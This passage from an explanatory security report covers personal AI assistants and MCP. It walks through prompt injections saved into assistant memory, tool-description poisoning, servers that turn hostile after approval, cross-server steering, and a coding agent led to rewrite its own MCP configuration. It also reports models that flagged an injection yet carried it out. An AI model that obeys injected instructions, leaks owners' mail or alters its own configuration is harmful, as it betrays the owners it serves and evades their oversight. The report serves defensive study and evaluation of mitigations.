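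|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 33 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 6 of 20 |

With the first request, the three models sent almost no email, so the zeros were weak evidence of whether the models would obey the rule. The second request changed two things at once, and Leong can't tell whether the missing content or the missing permission to send mattered more. Either way, an owner who sees no harm from a stored instruction shouldn't assume that the model has rejected it.

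The content of the saved memory also mattered. When asked to send an email, GPT-5.6-sol and Haiku copied the attacker on it in 11 of the 17 cases where memory contained a plain instruction to forward mail. They did so in none of the 23 cases where memory contained a warning, a request to verify the rule, or no mention of the attacker's address. Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models mostly saved a warning or nothing. Counting only calls to the save tool would therefore overstate the danger.

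These are the corrected figures from October 2026. In the earlier version of the paper, a bug discarded the saved rule and made several models look safer than they were.

Leong also tested six defenses on nine open-weight models that reliably saved the rule. The table covers the seven models whose undefended results could be reproduced, with 280 attacks per defense.

| Defense | Stage it could interrupt | Successful attacks |
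|---|---|---:|
| Two filters on the user's request | None, because the rule is in a document | 280 of 280 with each |
| Two filters on retrieved documents | Writing | 280 of 280 with each |
| Security rules in the system prompt | Acting | 280 of 280 |
| Removing the tool that recalls saved values | Reloading | 0 of 280 |

The document filters failed because the small models behind them didn't recognize the rule as hostile. Three larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1, each flagged the same document in all 50 trials and raised no false alarms on harmless documents. Leong tested them only as classifiers and with one attack document, so they may do worse against an attacker who adapts.

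Removing recall worked because the model never saw the saved rule, but some models found the rule again in its original document. Mistral Large 3, run on Amazon's hosting service, still sent mail to the attacker in 39 of 40 runs. GPT-5.1 did so in 74 of 99, each time after searching the documents again. When Leong also removed document search, GPT-5.1 sent the attacker no mail in 538 runs. The GPT-5.1 figures predate the bug fix, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the repeated searches are clear from the logs. An injected rule can return the same way through a personal assistant's mailbox, because a hostile email remains searchable after the owner has cleared the assistant's memory.

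### Limiting what later runs inherit

Reviewing memory writes is the most promising remedy, because the models mostly followed the instructions they had saved. Xu and colleagues recommend quarantining these writes but don't test this. In their shopping example, a fake question-and-answer section on a product page led Qwen to save an attacker's payment address. When the user later ordered a keyboard, Qwen entered that address as the payment recipient. If the harness had shown the user the exact text to be saved and the page it came from, the user could have stopped the write.

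Owners would soon tire of reviewing every note. The harness could request the owner's approval only when a run has read outside material and tries to save a payee, a recipient, a schedule or a standing rule. The harness should send this request itself, since a manipulated model may not. GPT-5.4 raised the tracker-link email with the user instead of changing the task list, but GLM-5 changed the list after receiving the same email. As with new jobs, an owner may still approve something false that looks plausible.

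Running background jobs in separate sessions takes little effort and removes one way for their text to reach the owner's chat. It does little against an injected instruction saved in a memory file, which a harness may load into every session by design. A scheduled briefing should therefore run in a separate session and have no tools that can change memory or the briefing's own instructions.

Expiry dates limit how long an injected instruction can keep working if it went undetected. A daily job that expires after 30 days runs about 30 times instead of indefinitely, but the first run may already have sent the invoices. OpenClaw can delete a one-time reminder after it runs. A harness could keep a remembered food preference indefinitely but require the owner to renew any memory that names a payee. Renewal has to come from the owner, because otherwise a hostile recurring task could extend itself.

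### Cleaning up after a compromise

Telling an assistant to stop following an injected instruction isn't enough if the instruction stays in its memory. In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) stored a preference for a risky tool in the memory of three models, then had the user correct the models in conversation. In every trial, the correction failed to last because the stored preference remained. Without a correction, the preference still had an effect after more than 30 rounds and carried over to unrelated tasks. A general rule about which tool to use applies to many more requests than a rule about one kind of order.

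The owner should first disable the scheduled jobs so that they can't act or rewrite anything during the cleanup. In OpenClaw, `openclaw automations list --all` includes the disabled jobs that the ordinary list leaves out. The owner can then inspect each job's prompt, scratch and run history, and remove any jobs that don't belong. The gateway also logs which run made each OpenClaw management request that used administrator rights, which can help trace a change to the conversation behind it.

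Removing the job leaves any other copies in place:

| Where a copy may remain | How it can return |
|---|---|
| Memory and workspace instruction files | A new session loads them |
| Scratch or prompts of other jobs | The next scheduled run loads them |
| Chat histories and named sessions | The next turn in that session includes them |
| Subagents that are still running | They already have the text in context |
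| The original email, web page or shared note | A later search finds it again |
| Backups | Someone restores them |

Searching memory for one known phrase may miss some copies of an injected instruction. In Leong's tests, four of the nine open-weight models saved the hostile rule under more than one name in nearly every undefended run. One of them stored the attacker's address separately as a monitoring contact, so deleting the rule would have left the address behind. Owners should search for addresses, account numbers and links as well as the instruction's wording, and read short memory files in full.

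OpenClaw's move away from heartbeats leaves further copies of HEARTBEAT.md. It archives the imported file under `backups/heartbeat-migration/` in its state directory, and sometimes keeps another copy beside the file's old location. The running system doesn't load these copies, but the model could open one while searching for old notes. An owner who needs them as evidence should move them somewhere the assistant can't read.

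The owner also has to check what the earlier runs did in other accounts. Deleting every copy of an instruction won't recall an email or cancel a payment, and a forwarding rule that the assistant created in the mailbox will keep working even if the owner uninstalls the assistant.

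## How an external MCP server can steer the assistant

A harness normally puts an MCP server's tool descriptions into the context of any run that can use those tools. If the descriptions contain hostile text, clearing the assistant's memory doesn't help, because the next such run loads them again. In the running example, the company behind the notes service now writes part of what the model reads, even in conversations unrelated to notes.

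### What the server's author writes and the model reads

In MCP, the client is the part of the harness that communicates with a server. Earlier versions of the protocol required the client and server to agree on a version and a set of features when they connected. The current specification, dated 28 July 2026, removed that exchange, according to its changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The client now includes its version and supported features in every request, and can call `server/discover` to learn what the server supports.

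According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a client sends a `tools/list` request to find out what a server offers. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which defines the arguments the tool accepts. When the owner asks the assistant to save the boiler price, the model picks the tool for creating notes and writes the arguments. The client sends them in a `tools/call` request, and the harness adds the server's result to the model's context. The server's author can supply text at every stage.

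| Stage | Text from the server | When it has its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Optional instructions for using the whole server | Before any tool call |
| Tool list | Names, descriptions and explanations of each argument | While the model chooses a tool and fills in its arguments |
| Result | Notes, search results, links to further material | After the call |
| Failed call | An error message, which clients should show the model so that it can try again | Before the next attempt |
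| Request for more input | A question for the owner or a prompt for the model | Partway through a call |

Servers can also attach annotations to their tools, for example to describe a tool as read-only or destructive (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026, *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*). The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server. If a client skips confirmation for read-only tools without checking who labeled them, a malicious server can avoid the prompt by labeling a destructive tool as read-only.

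The specification recommends, but doesn't require, that applications ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and show the user what data they will send. When the briefing runs at 07:00, nobody is there to confirm anything.

### Instructions in tool descriptions

In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs described an attack it called tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains instructions that serve the server's author. For example, the notes server's description could include an instruction to add related emails to every new note. When the owner asks the assistant to save a boiler price, the model searches the mailbox and the notes company receives private mail, with both the mail tool and the notes tool working as designed.

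A model can't ignore every instruction in a tool description, since legitimate descriptions contain them too. For example, a description may have to include an instruction to look up a note's identifier before deleting the note. A malicious instruction in a description also reaches the model before it has called any tool, and can take effect even if the model never calls the tool being described.

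Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tested 18 models in July 2026. They connected each model to a malicious server and to a legitimate one with tools for handling files and making web requests. The user's request was always harmless. They tried 45 attack scenarios, 26 of them in tool descriptions, through 11 frameworks (software kits for building assistants) and directly through OpenAI's programming interface. They counted an attack as successful if the model made a call containing the attacker's address, read a planted file, or caused a request to reach that address. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of 9,215 completed runs, but the success rate varied widely between models.

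| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| GLM-5 | 24.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The framework mattered much less. Nine of the 12 setups had overall rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, although individual models' rates varied more across frameworks. None of the frameworks checked descriptions for hostile text. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6%, because it refuses to register two tools with the same name, which blocked some attacks before the model read anything. AG2's rate was 4.6% because it rarely completed the outgoing call, even when the model had requested it.

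Not every successful attack in this test was a theft. The researchers confirmed that a planted secret reached the attacker's address in 255 runs, or 2.8% of the total. But about half of the successful attacks called a tool on the malicious server itself, which recorded the call and sent nothing further. A real attacker would have received whatever those calls contained, so the true rate of theft is probably between 2.8% and 22.9%.

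The low rates for the newest Claude models come from a fixed set of attacks based on published techniques. The models may have been trained on similar attacks, and an attacker who adapts to a particular model could succeed more often. A warning from the model also doesn't mean that it has refused. In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the prompt injection and then carried it out.

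Older results were worse. *MCPTox* (2025), a benchmark built on real MCP servers, reported attack success rates of up to 72.8%. According to *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), MCPTox covered 1,348 malicious cases across 45 servers, 353 tools and 20 agent setups, and found that more capable models were often easier to exploit. That no longer holds in general. In the July tests, Anthropic's newer models resisted far better than its older ones, while Mistral Large 3 did worse than its predecessor. The top rates from MCPTox and from Shaikh and Montaruli aren't directly comparable, because MCPTox counted calls that a model wrote, whereas Shaikh and Montaruli counted only calls that the harness sent. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) cautions that even a fully reproducible MCP security test can report an outcome that depends partly on how the researchers labeled the cases.

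Overt tool poisoning seems to be rare in practice. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) scanned the source code of 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry and found no cases. The scan looked for known patterns, so it could have missed disguised instructions. It also covered only servers with public code. An attacker has little reason to publish a hostile description in that code, because a remote server can return a different description from the published one.

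### Changes after the owner approves a server

An owner who approves the notes server has seen, at most, the tool descriptions it had that day, and the specification allows a server's tool list to change later. An honest server should notify subscribed clients of changes, and each list includes a time limit that suggests when to fetch it again. These rules only keep the client's copy up to date. The client may still pass new descriptions to the model without asking the owner.

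Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, tested eight techniques with a real client and server, including a change made after approval. The protocol did not require a new approval for any of them, and the results were the same with three independent server libraries. Rashidi also showed that the approval window can omit some of what the model receives. These tests concern what the protocol requires, so a particular product may still protect its users by asking for approval again.

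*MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of MCP threats, lists several ways a trusted server can become malicious. The server's operator can replace the tool descriptions, redirect the connection to another machine, or change a tool's code without changing its description. A component the server depends on can also become malicious. The changes can be gradual enough that no single one looks suspicious.

Most changes are benign, which makes malicious ones harder to notice. Kraishan compared 8,900 registry servers that had published more than one version. Between versions, 51.1% changed their general description, software packages or network address. For 40.6% of the servers, at least one change left all the identifiers the same, and 4.2% moved their connection to a different host. Kraishan doesn't claim that any of these moves were malicious. The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so nobody can use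 it to check whether the text the model reads has changed.

The best-known malicious server stole email through its own code and didn't need to fool a model. In September 2025 a developer using the name "phanpak" published postmark-mcp on npm, a public library of software packages. According to The Hacker News (2025), it copied the email service Postmark's official package, which lets assistants send mail. Koi Security, which discovered the attack, found that versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked normally. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line of code that sent the developer a blind copy of every email. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) also dates the malicious behavior to that version.

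An assistant using the package could write exactly the email its owner wanted, and the server would then add the developer as an extra recipient. The change never appeared in the model's context, so the model's resistance to prompt injection made no difference. The developer would have received every email sent this way, including password resets and invoices.

ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) gives the upload date as 15 September, only two days before the malicious release, so the run of clean versions doesn't establish a long effort to win trust. SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* reported 1,500 downloads a week, while Paubox gave a total of 1,643. Koi Security reported thousands of stolen emails, but download counts don't measure how many people sent mail through the package. The developer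 later deleted the package from npm, which prevented new installations but left existing copies in place.

A malicious server can also leave its tool descriptions unchanged and start returning false results. In *TrustShiftProbe*, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) simulated servers that returned correct results at first and manipulated ones after a certain number of calls. They gave six models 360 tasks in areas such as financial analysis and navigation. The attack succeeded in 69.5% of sessions in which a manipulated result reached the model. The rate for Claude Opus 4.8 was 70.9%, although only 1.5% of Shaikh and Montaruli's attacks succeeded against that model.

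The two tests measured different weaknesses. Most of the successful attacks in *TrustShiftProbe* supplied wrong or incomplete data, while attempts to extract secrets usually failed. Models have learned to resist suspicious commands, but a model with only one source for a share price can't check whether the price is correct. The average also includes an attack in which the server stopped returning data, which succeeded almost every time because the model had no data to use.

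Rostamzadeh and colleagues argue that the server's initial honest phase makes the model less likely to resist the later attack. They leave a comparison of different starting points for the attack to future work, so this explanation is untested. The delay does let the server pass an inspection done only before the owner starts using it.

### One server's influence over another's tools

The tool descriptions from all connected servers usually end up in the same context. A malicious notes server therefore doesn't need its own access to the mailbox, because its text can influence how the model uses the mail tools. This makes the assistant a confused deputy. The mail server receives a valid request from an authorized assistant and cannot detect that another company's description prompted it.

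Shaikh and Montaruli found direct evidence of this in 742 successful attacks, where the attacker's address received a web request that only the honest server's tools could send. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* also describes MCP-ITP, an attack method in which a poisoned description steers the model's use of a different, more powerful tool, without the model ever calling the poisoned one. Shaikh and Montaruli cite a success rate of 84.2% for it. MCP-ITP generates its descriptions automatically, which is another reason not to treat success rates from a fixed set of attacks as an upper limit.

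Two servers can also offer tools with the same name, such as `search`. The specification doesn't require tool names or server names to be unique across servers, and it recommends that clients add a distinguishing prefix. Without one, a malicious tool might replace a legitimate one. In five of Shaikh and Montaruli's 12 setups, their own connecting code kept the malicious version when names collided, because the frameworks would otherwise have failed or dropped one of the tools. Their rates may therefore be somewhat higher than they would be for a client with proper prefixes.

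*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports figures from MCPBench, which used 847 scenarios and three models from 2024. Attacks that spread between servers succeeded in 61.3% of cases with MCP and 19.7% with tools connected in other ways. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these rates are out of date. But the comparison used the same models with and without MCP, so it suggests that the way a harness connects its tools can add to the risk.

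### Hostile content from an honest server

A legitimate server can deliver an attack if it returns text written by strangers. In May 2025 Invariant Labs demonstrated this with GitHub's official MCP server, which lets an assistant work with code repositories (*GitHub MCP Exploited*, 2025). The attacker only needed to file an issue, which is a public comment or request, in a repository the assistant would read. When the assistant looked through the issues, the attacker's text led it to open the user's private repositories and leak information from them.

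The demonstration used Claude Desktop, and heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* notes that it did not rely on a bug in GitHub's server. The server worked through the user's account, so it could reach everything the user could. Willison (2025), in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, points out that this one server provided all three capabilities needed for data theft. It could send data out by submitting pull requests, which are proposed changes that anyone can read if the repository is public.

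Current models resist commands in tool results much better, as the coding tests by He and colleagues showed. But a server that isn't malicious can still return false information that contains no command, such as a note someone shared with the owner that lists a new bank account for the plumber.

### Requests to the owner or the model

Servers can make requests while they handle a call. Elicitation lets a server request information from the user, such as a missing date or permission to delete a file. Sampling lets it submit a prompt to the client's model and receive the answer. A malicious server could use sampling to submit prompts for its own purposes and run up the owner's bill. An older option also let the server request that the client add context from other connected servers to the prompt.

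Under the July 2026 specification, a server may make these requests only while it is processing a request from the client, so that users never receive a prompt unconnected to something they or their assistant started (Model Context Protocol, 2026). To make such a request, the server returns a result marked `input_required` instead of a final result. The client collects the answer and repeats the original call with the answer attached.

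This removes unsolicited requests, but a malicious server can wait for the next call. If the morning briefing checks the owner's notes, the notes server is called every day.

According to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026), sampling still works but new software shouldn't adopt it. The maintainers can remove it no earlier than the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027. Documentation for the protocol's Python toolkit shows that servers can no longer send sampling requests the old way, but can still include them in results, and that these requests reach the same functions in the client. An assistant that accepted sampling before this change may therefore still accept it. The option to add context from other servers is also listed for removal.

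Elicitation isn't deprecated, and it will probably remain the bigger risk. A server's question appears in the assistant's window, so the owner may think the assistant is asking. A malicious server could ask for the owner's email password while saving a note. Clients can reduce this risk by clearly showing which server sent each question.

An optional extension called MCP Apps also lets servers supply whole interactive pages. The client displays them in an isolated frame, and any action started from the page goes through the same consent checks as a tool call. Isolating the page won't stop an owner from typing a password into it, though. Akamai, which sells security services, warns of a hypothetical phishing attack that uses such pages and exploits people's trust in what appears inside their assistant. Shaikh and Montaruli's 25 classes of attack include neither elicitation nor sampling, so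 their success rates don't cover these risks.

### What each defense misses

Software makers disagree about who should check what a server supplies. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organizations, which rejected all five. The makers of LangChain, a widely used framework, replied that their library should pass on information exactly as the server provides it. The team behind MCP's developer toolkit pointed to the application's review of tool calls. Microsoft replied that an attacker would already have to control the server, and that its documentation treats MCP servers as trusted. Trusting a server is reasonable when a company runs it itself, but someone who picks a notes service from a public registry has little basis for such trust. In practice, the assistant's harness and its owner have to do the checking.

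| Defense | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning tool definitions and asking again when they change | A description rewritten after approval | A description that was hostile from the start, new code behind the same description, hostile results |
| Signing | An impostor, or someone who alters the software on its way to the owner | A publisher who turns hostile, hostile text from an honest server |
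| Scanning | Familiar kinds of hostile wording | New or disguised wording, text in results, changes after the scan |
| Keeping servers in separate sessions | One server's influence over another's tools | A single server with private data and a way to send it out, false results |

To pin a definition, the client stores a digital fingerprint of the text the owner approved and compares it with each later version. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) describes how companies can do this for many servers at once through a shared gateway. The approval window has to show the exact text the model will receive, or the owner may approve and pin hidden instructions. It should also highlight any changes, because servers often revise their descriptions for good reasons, and an owner who has to reread the whole text every time will soon stop reading.

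Pinning tool definitions wouldn't have caught postmark-mcp, because the theft didn't require changing anything the model read. Pinning the package to version 1.0.15 would have kept the malicious line off the owner's computer, but it would also have kept out any later security fixes. The owner of the example assistant can't pin the notes service's code, because it runs on another company's machines.

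A signature would have helped against postmark-mcp only if the owner had checked that the signer was Postmark. The package's developer could have validly signed version 1.0.16, just like the earlier versions. Shaikh and Montaruli recommend signing tool definitions but don't test it.

In one test, a scanner caught 20 of 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 legitimate tool descriptions. Six of those nine descriptions had good reason to mention another tool. Attackers can also split an instruction across several descriptions, as the ShareLock method does, so a scanner that checks each description separately may find nothing wrong. Because the MCP specification lets a server offer different tools to different accounts, a scan without the owner's login may not cover the tools the owner's assistant receives.

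Checking results while the assistant works can catch some attacks that an earlier scan can't. Rostamzadeh and colleagues built a monitor called SHIELD that learns what a server's normal answers look like and blocks unusual ones. It lowered the average success rate of their attacks from 69.5% to 42.7% and wrongly flagged 7.7% of legitimate responses. It made almost no difference when a server stopped returning data, because it can't replace the missing data. It also did poorly when false data looked normal. For example, attacks that returned genuine information about the wrong company still succeeded 74.0% of the time. SHIELD also has to learn from a period of legitimate answers, so a server that is malicious from the first call could give it the wrong baseline.

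Keeping servers in separate sessions is the most effective way to stop one server from misusing another's tools. If the notes server's descriptions never enter a session with access to the mailbox, they can't lead the model to search it. In Shaikh and Montaruli's 742 cases, the malicious server's text relied on the honest server's web tools being in the same session. Separation is less convenient, because the assistant can no longer move an email into a note in one step. If it instead passes the text from one session to another, the text can carry false information, and the model may give an instruction in it more authority in the second session than it had in the first.

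Keeping servers separate wouldn't have prevented the GitHub attack, which needed only one. The owner would have to limit what that server can access, for example by using a login that can't open private repositories while the assistant reads public issues.

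## Security flaws in MCP servers, launchers and logins

An MCP server is an ordinary program with privileges, so an attacker can exploit a bug in one without fooling a model. The same is true of bugs in the launcher, the part of the client that starts a server on the owner's computer, and in the login that protects a server on the internet.

### How a client starts a local server

Suppose the notes company also offers a version of its server that runs on the owner's computer. To install it, the owner adds the name of a program, its arguments and often a key for the notes account to the assistant's configuration. The client runs that command and exchanges messages with the program through standard input and output, the basic text channels of any program. MCP calls this an STDIO connection. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends it for local servers because it limits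 access to the server to just the client. A local server that listens on a network port is easier to attack, since other programs and sometimes web pages can reach it.

But the configuration entry is an instruction to run a program, and the client can only check whether the command starts an MCP server by running it. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* (April 2026) reports that MCP's official toolkits return an error if the command starts something else, but only after the command has run. The command runs with the client's privileges, which on a personal computer usually cover all of the owner's files. Anyone who can write the configuration can therefore run any program on the machine.

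The MCP guidance requires clients with one-click installation to show the full, exact command, warn that it will run code, and wait for the user's approval. This stops a website from hiding a harmful command behind an "install" button. It helps less if the command tells a launcher such as npx to download and run a package, because the user then sees the package's name but none of its code.

### Who could write the configuration

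OX Security looked for products in which someone other than the owner could supply the command. The first it found was GPT Researcher, an open-source research assistant with a form for adding MCP servers. Any command a user entered in the form ran on the machine hosting the software. OX listed ten products with similar flaws and rated all the flaws critical except Upsonic's, which it rated high.

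| Product | CVE | Who could run a command | Status in OX's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Researcher | CVE-2025-65720 | Someone using its interface | Reported |
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 | A logged-in user | Patched |
| Agent Zero | CVE-2026-30624 | Anyone who could reach it | Reported |
| Fay | CVE-2026-30618 | Anyone who could reach it | Reported |
| Bisheng | CVE-2026-33224 | A logged-in user, but anyone could register | Patched |
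| Langchain-Chatchat | CVE-2026-30617 | Anyone who could reach it | Reported |
| Jaaz | CVE-2026-33224 | Anyone who could reach it | Reported |
| Upsonic | CVE-2026-30625 | Someone who got around its list of allowed commands | Warning issued |
| Windsurf | CVE-2026-30615 | Someone whose text the model read | Reported |
| DocsGPT | CVE-2026-26015 | Someone who could alter a connection request | Patched |

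Bisheng and Jaaz have the same CVE number in OX's list, so one of the two is probably a misprint.

OX also ran commands on six live commercial platforms. One was Letta AI, a service for building assistants with memory. Its web page offered only remote MCP connections, but its server also accepted a request for a local one. OX got past a stricter defense in Flowise, another tool for building assistants. Flowise allowed only certain programs and removed special characters, but one of the allowed programs could start others.

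The Windsurf case is the most relevant to a personal assistant. Windsurf is a code editor with a built-in AI agent that could edit its own MCP configuration. Hostile text led the agent to add an entry without showing the user the change, and the command in that entry ran immediately. OX calls this a "zero-click" attack, although in its demonstration the user first copied a prompt from the attacker's website, then didn't have to approve anything. An owner who denies an assistant the command line but lets it edit files should also stop it from editing its MCP configuration.

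In a separate trial, OX submitted a malicious test entry to 11 MCP marketplaces, and nine accepted it. A marketplace listing is therefore weak evidence that anyone has checked a server, though the trial doesn't show how many people would have installed the test entry.

OX's headline figures are harder to interpret. It counts more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. The downloads include copies on computers where only the owner can write the configuration, so a stranger can't use the launcher. The commands OX ran on six live platforms are better evidence of real risk.

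### The dispute between OX Security and Anthropic

OX asked Anthropic, which created MCP, to change the official toolkits, but Anthropic declined and called the behavior expected. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that Anthropic said this was not a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with STDIO connections and to say that developers are responsible for securing their own code.

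OX answered that developers aren't security engineers, and that tens of thousands of them can't be expected to discover the same danger independently. It proposed that the toolkit either let users choose only from commands the developer had set in advance, or refuse arbitrary commands unless the developer turned on an option labeled unsafe.

Whether Anthropic's reply is right depends on who writes the configuration. If the owner writes it, the reply is right, because the launcher exists to run the owner's command. The reply doesn't fit a web service where visitors fill in the configuration, because the person giving permission there is the attacker, or Windsurf, where nobody gave permission. The MCP guidance makes a similar distinction. It describes STDIO as "not inherently vulnerable", but warns that when a separate program starts STDIO servers on request, a flaw in a web page can give an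 attacker control of the machine.

OX's first remedy would suit a hosted service, which can decide in advance which servers its customers may start. It would suit a personal assistant less well, because the owner wants to add servers the developer has never heard of. OX's own attack on Flowise showed that a shorter list, which allows only certain programs, is also weak. The option labeled unsafe wouldn't have stopped a developer determined to ignore the label, but many of the affected developers seem not to have realized they were passing a stranger's text to a launcher. A warning in the code would have reached them sooner than one in a security policy, so OX has the better argument on that point.

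### Tokens and scopes on remote servers

The notes service in the running example is remote, so the assistant doesn't run the company's code. Instead it needs a way to prove that it may use the owner's notes. MCP bases this on OAuth, the standard behind most "connect your account" buttons. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes the process:

1. The client contacts the notes server without a credential. The server refuses, and tells the client where to find its authorization server, which handles logins.
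2. The client opens that login page in the owner's browser, and the owner approves the connection.
3. The browser returns a short-lived code to the client, which exchanges it for an access token.
4. The client sends the token with every later request to the notes server.

A token carries scopes, which are named permissions such as `files:read`. The client should request only the scopes it needs, and the server can require more when the assistant attempts something new. But if the server's first refusal doesn't name any scopes, the client normally requests every scope the server advertises. The owner of a badly designed server may therefore see a request for full access even if the assistant only needs to read one note.

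The login process also creates risks because the client follows web addresses that the server supplies. Before the assistant has called any tool, a malicious server could harm the owner by supplying an address inside the owner's home network, or one that runs code when the client opens it. The MCP guidance requires clients to accept only ordinary web addresses for the login page and not to open them through a command shell. For clients that run on a server, it also recommends blocking requests to private networks.

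### When the server is the confused deputy

Many servers hold a second credential, which gives them access to another service. Suppose a notes server can file the owner's emails as notes. The assistant has a token for the notes server, and the server has its own credential for the mailbox. If the server doesn't require callers to log in, or doesn't check whose mailbox a request concerns, a stranger can read the owner's mail through it. The server is then the confused deputy, rather than the assistant. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* describes open servers of this kind as privileged proxies.

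A server with a working login can still become a confused deputy. The notes service may use one identity with the mail provider for all the assistants that connect to it. Once the owner has approved that identity, the mail provider may store the approval in the browser and skip the consent page next time. An attacker can then register their own program with the notes service and send the owner a link. If the owner clicks it, the attacker's program gets access as the owner without the owner seeing a consent page. To prevent this, the MCP guidance requires the notes service to get the owner's approval for each new program before contacting the mail provider.

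A third mistake is token passthrough, in which a server accepts a token issued for a different service and forwards it. The receiving service can't identify who is making the request and may log it under the wrong identity.

### How the authorization rules have changed

MCP's first version, from November 2024, had no authorization framework. Each of the four revisions since then has changed the rules.

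| Revision | Main change | Danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Adds an optional framework based on OAuth 2.1 | Servers with no common way to check logins |
| June 2025 | Ties each token to one server and forbids passthrough | A malicious server that reuses a token elsewhere |
| November 2025 | Lets servers request further scopes when needed | Broad permissions from the start |
| July 2026 | Makes clients check which authorization server sent a login response | A malicious authorization server that obtains another's login codes |

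The March 2025 Model Context Protocol rules already required clients to use PKCE, a technique that makes a login code useless to anyone who intercepts it. But they didn't require clients to specify which server a token was for, so a malicious notes server might have received a token that the owner's mail server would also accept. Since June 2025, clients must name the intended server when they request a token, and servers must reject tokens issued for another server. According to Model Context Protocol, this is meant to keep malicious servers from obtaining tokens. The protection depends on the authorization server supporting the feature and the receiving server checking whom the token was issued for.

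The July 2026 revision addresses an attack on assistants that connect to several remote servers, which may use different authorization servers. An attacker who controls one authorization server can try to make the client send it a code issued by a legitimate one. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the client also sends the secret needed to redeem the code. The client must now record which authorization server it expects before it opens the browser, and compare that with the name in the response. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), it must also store credentials separately for each authorization server and never reuse them with another.

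The client still skips this check if an authorization server neither sends its name nor advertises that it does. The maintainers expect to make sending the name mandatory in a future revision.

The same revision changes how clients identify themselves. The maintainers now discourage clients from registering automatically with each new authorization server. They prefer that a client point to a description of itself on a website its maker controls. This proves who owns the website, but not which program on the user's computer will receive the login code. Malware on that computer could claim to be a well-known assistant, and the consent page would show that assistant's name.

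All four revisions leave authorization optional. Their authorization rules also exclude STDIO servers, which should instead take credentials from their environment, the settings the client passes to the program at startup. The credential is often a static key saved in the configuration file. Anyone who copies the file can use the key, which may keep working until someone revokes it. OAuth access tokens can expire within hours and carry narrow scopes, although a client may also hold a longer-lived refresh token for getting new ones. The owner of a local server can get some of the same benefit by creating a separate key with few permissions and an expiry date, if the service offers one.

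### Servers that anyone can reach

The MCP specification makes authorization optional, so a server can comply with it and still accept requests from anyone. In May 2026, Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 exposed MCP servers that required no credentials to connect, at 8,758 internet addresses. Censys, which scans the whole internet, says developers generally intend MCP servers for a local or trusted network. All MCP servers respond to the same standard requests, so one simple program can list the tools on any of them.

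Earlier counts were much lower. TrendAI's *MCP Security* found 492 servers without a login or encryption. Goldberg, in *Exposing the Unseen*, found 1,862 exposed servers and checked 119 by hand, all of which listed their tools without requiring a login. Some of the increase must come from the growth of MCP, but the three teams searched in different ways, so their counts can't be used to calculate a growth rate. The counts also don't show what share of all servers is open, or how many of the open ones are dangerous. A server that can read a mailbox certainly needs a login, but one that searches public documentation may not.

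A personal user could expose an MCP server to the internet by accident. Someone who wants to reach their notes from both a laptop and a phone might run the server on a rented machine, and some servers accept connections from any network by default.

### Ordinary bugs in official servers

An MCP server that requires a login can still be insecure if its code is careless. Akamai used an automated tool to review about 300 official MCP servers and reported flaws in three that give assistants access to databases.

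| Server | Flaw | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Apache Doris | Checked the query but not the database name, so an attacker could hide commands there | Fixed in December 2025, about a month after Akamai's report |
| Apache Pinot | Required no login over the network, and checked only that a query began with the right word | Gained an optional login in October 2025, but the weak query check remained |
| Alibaba RDS | Returned descriptions of database tables to anyone who could connect | Alibaba decided not to fix it |

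The Pinot flaw has the maximum severity score of 10.0. The Doris server assigned each user a clearance level and validated queries, but an attacker could bypass these protections through one unchecked field.

Akamai presents the three as examples of a wider problem and doesn't give a total for the rest, so the failure rate can't be taken as three in 300. Few individuals run these databases, but the mistakes are old and common, and any small notes server could contain them too. Akamai expected a baseline of security across official servers but found wide variation, because the specification leaves developers to decide how a server communicates with the system behind it.

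### Assistants that install abandoned servers

Owners increasingly ask an assistant to install an MCP server, and it may choose one that nobody maintains. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) reports on the security company Glow's study of real coding sessions. In one session, a developer asked for a GitHub server. GitHub maintains its own, but the agent installed an old Anthropic reference server that its maintainers had archived in May 2025.

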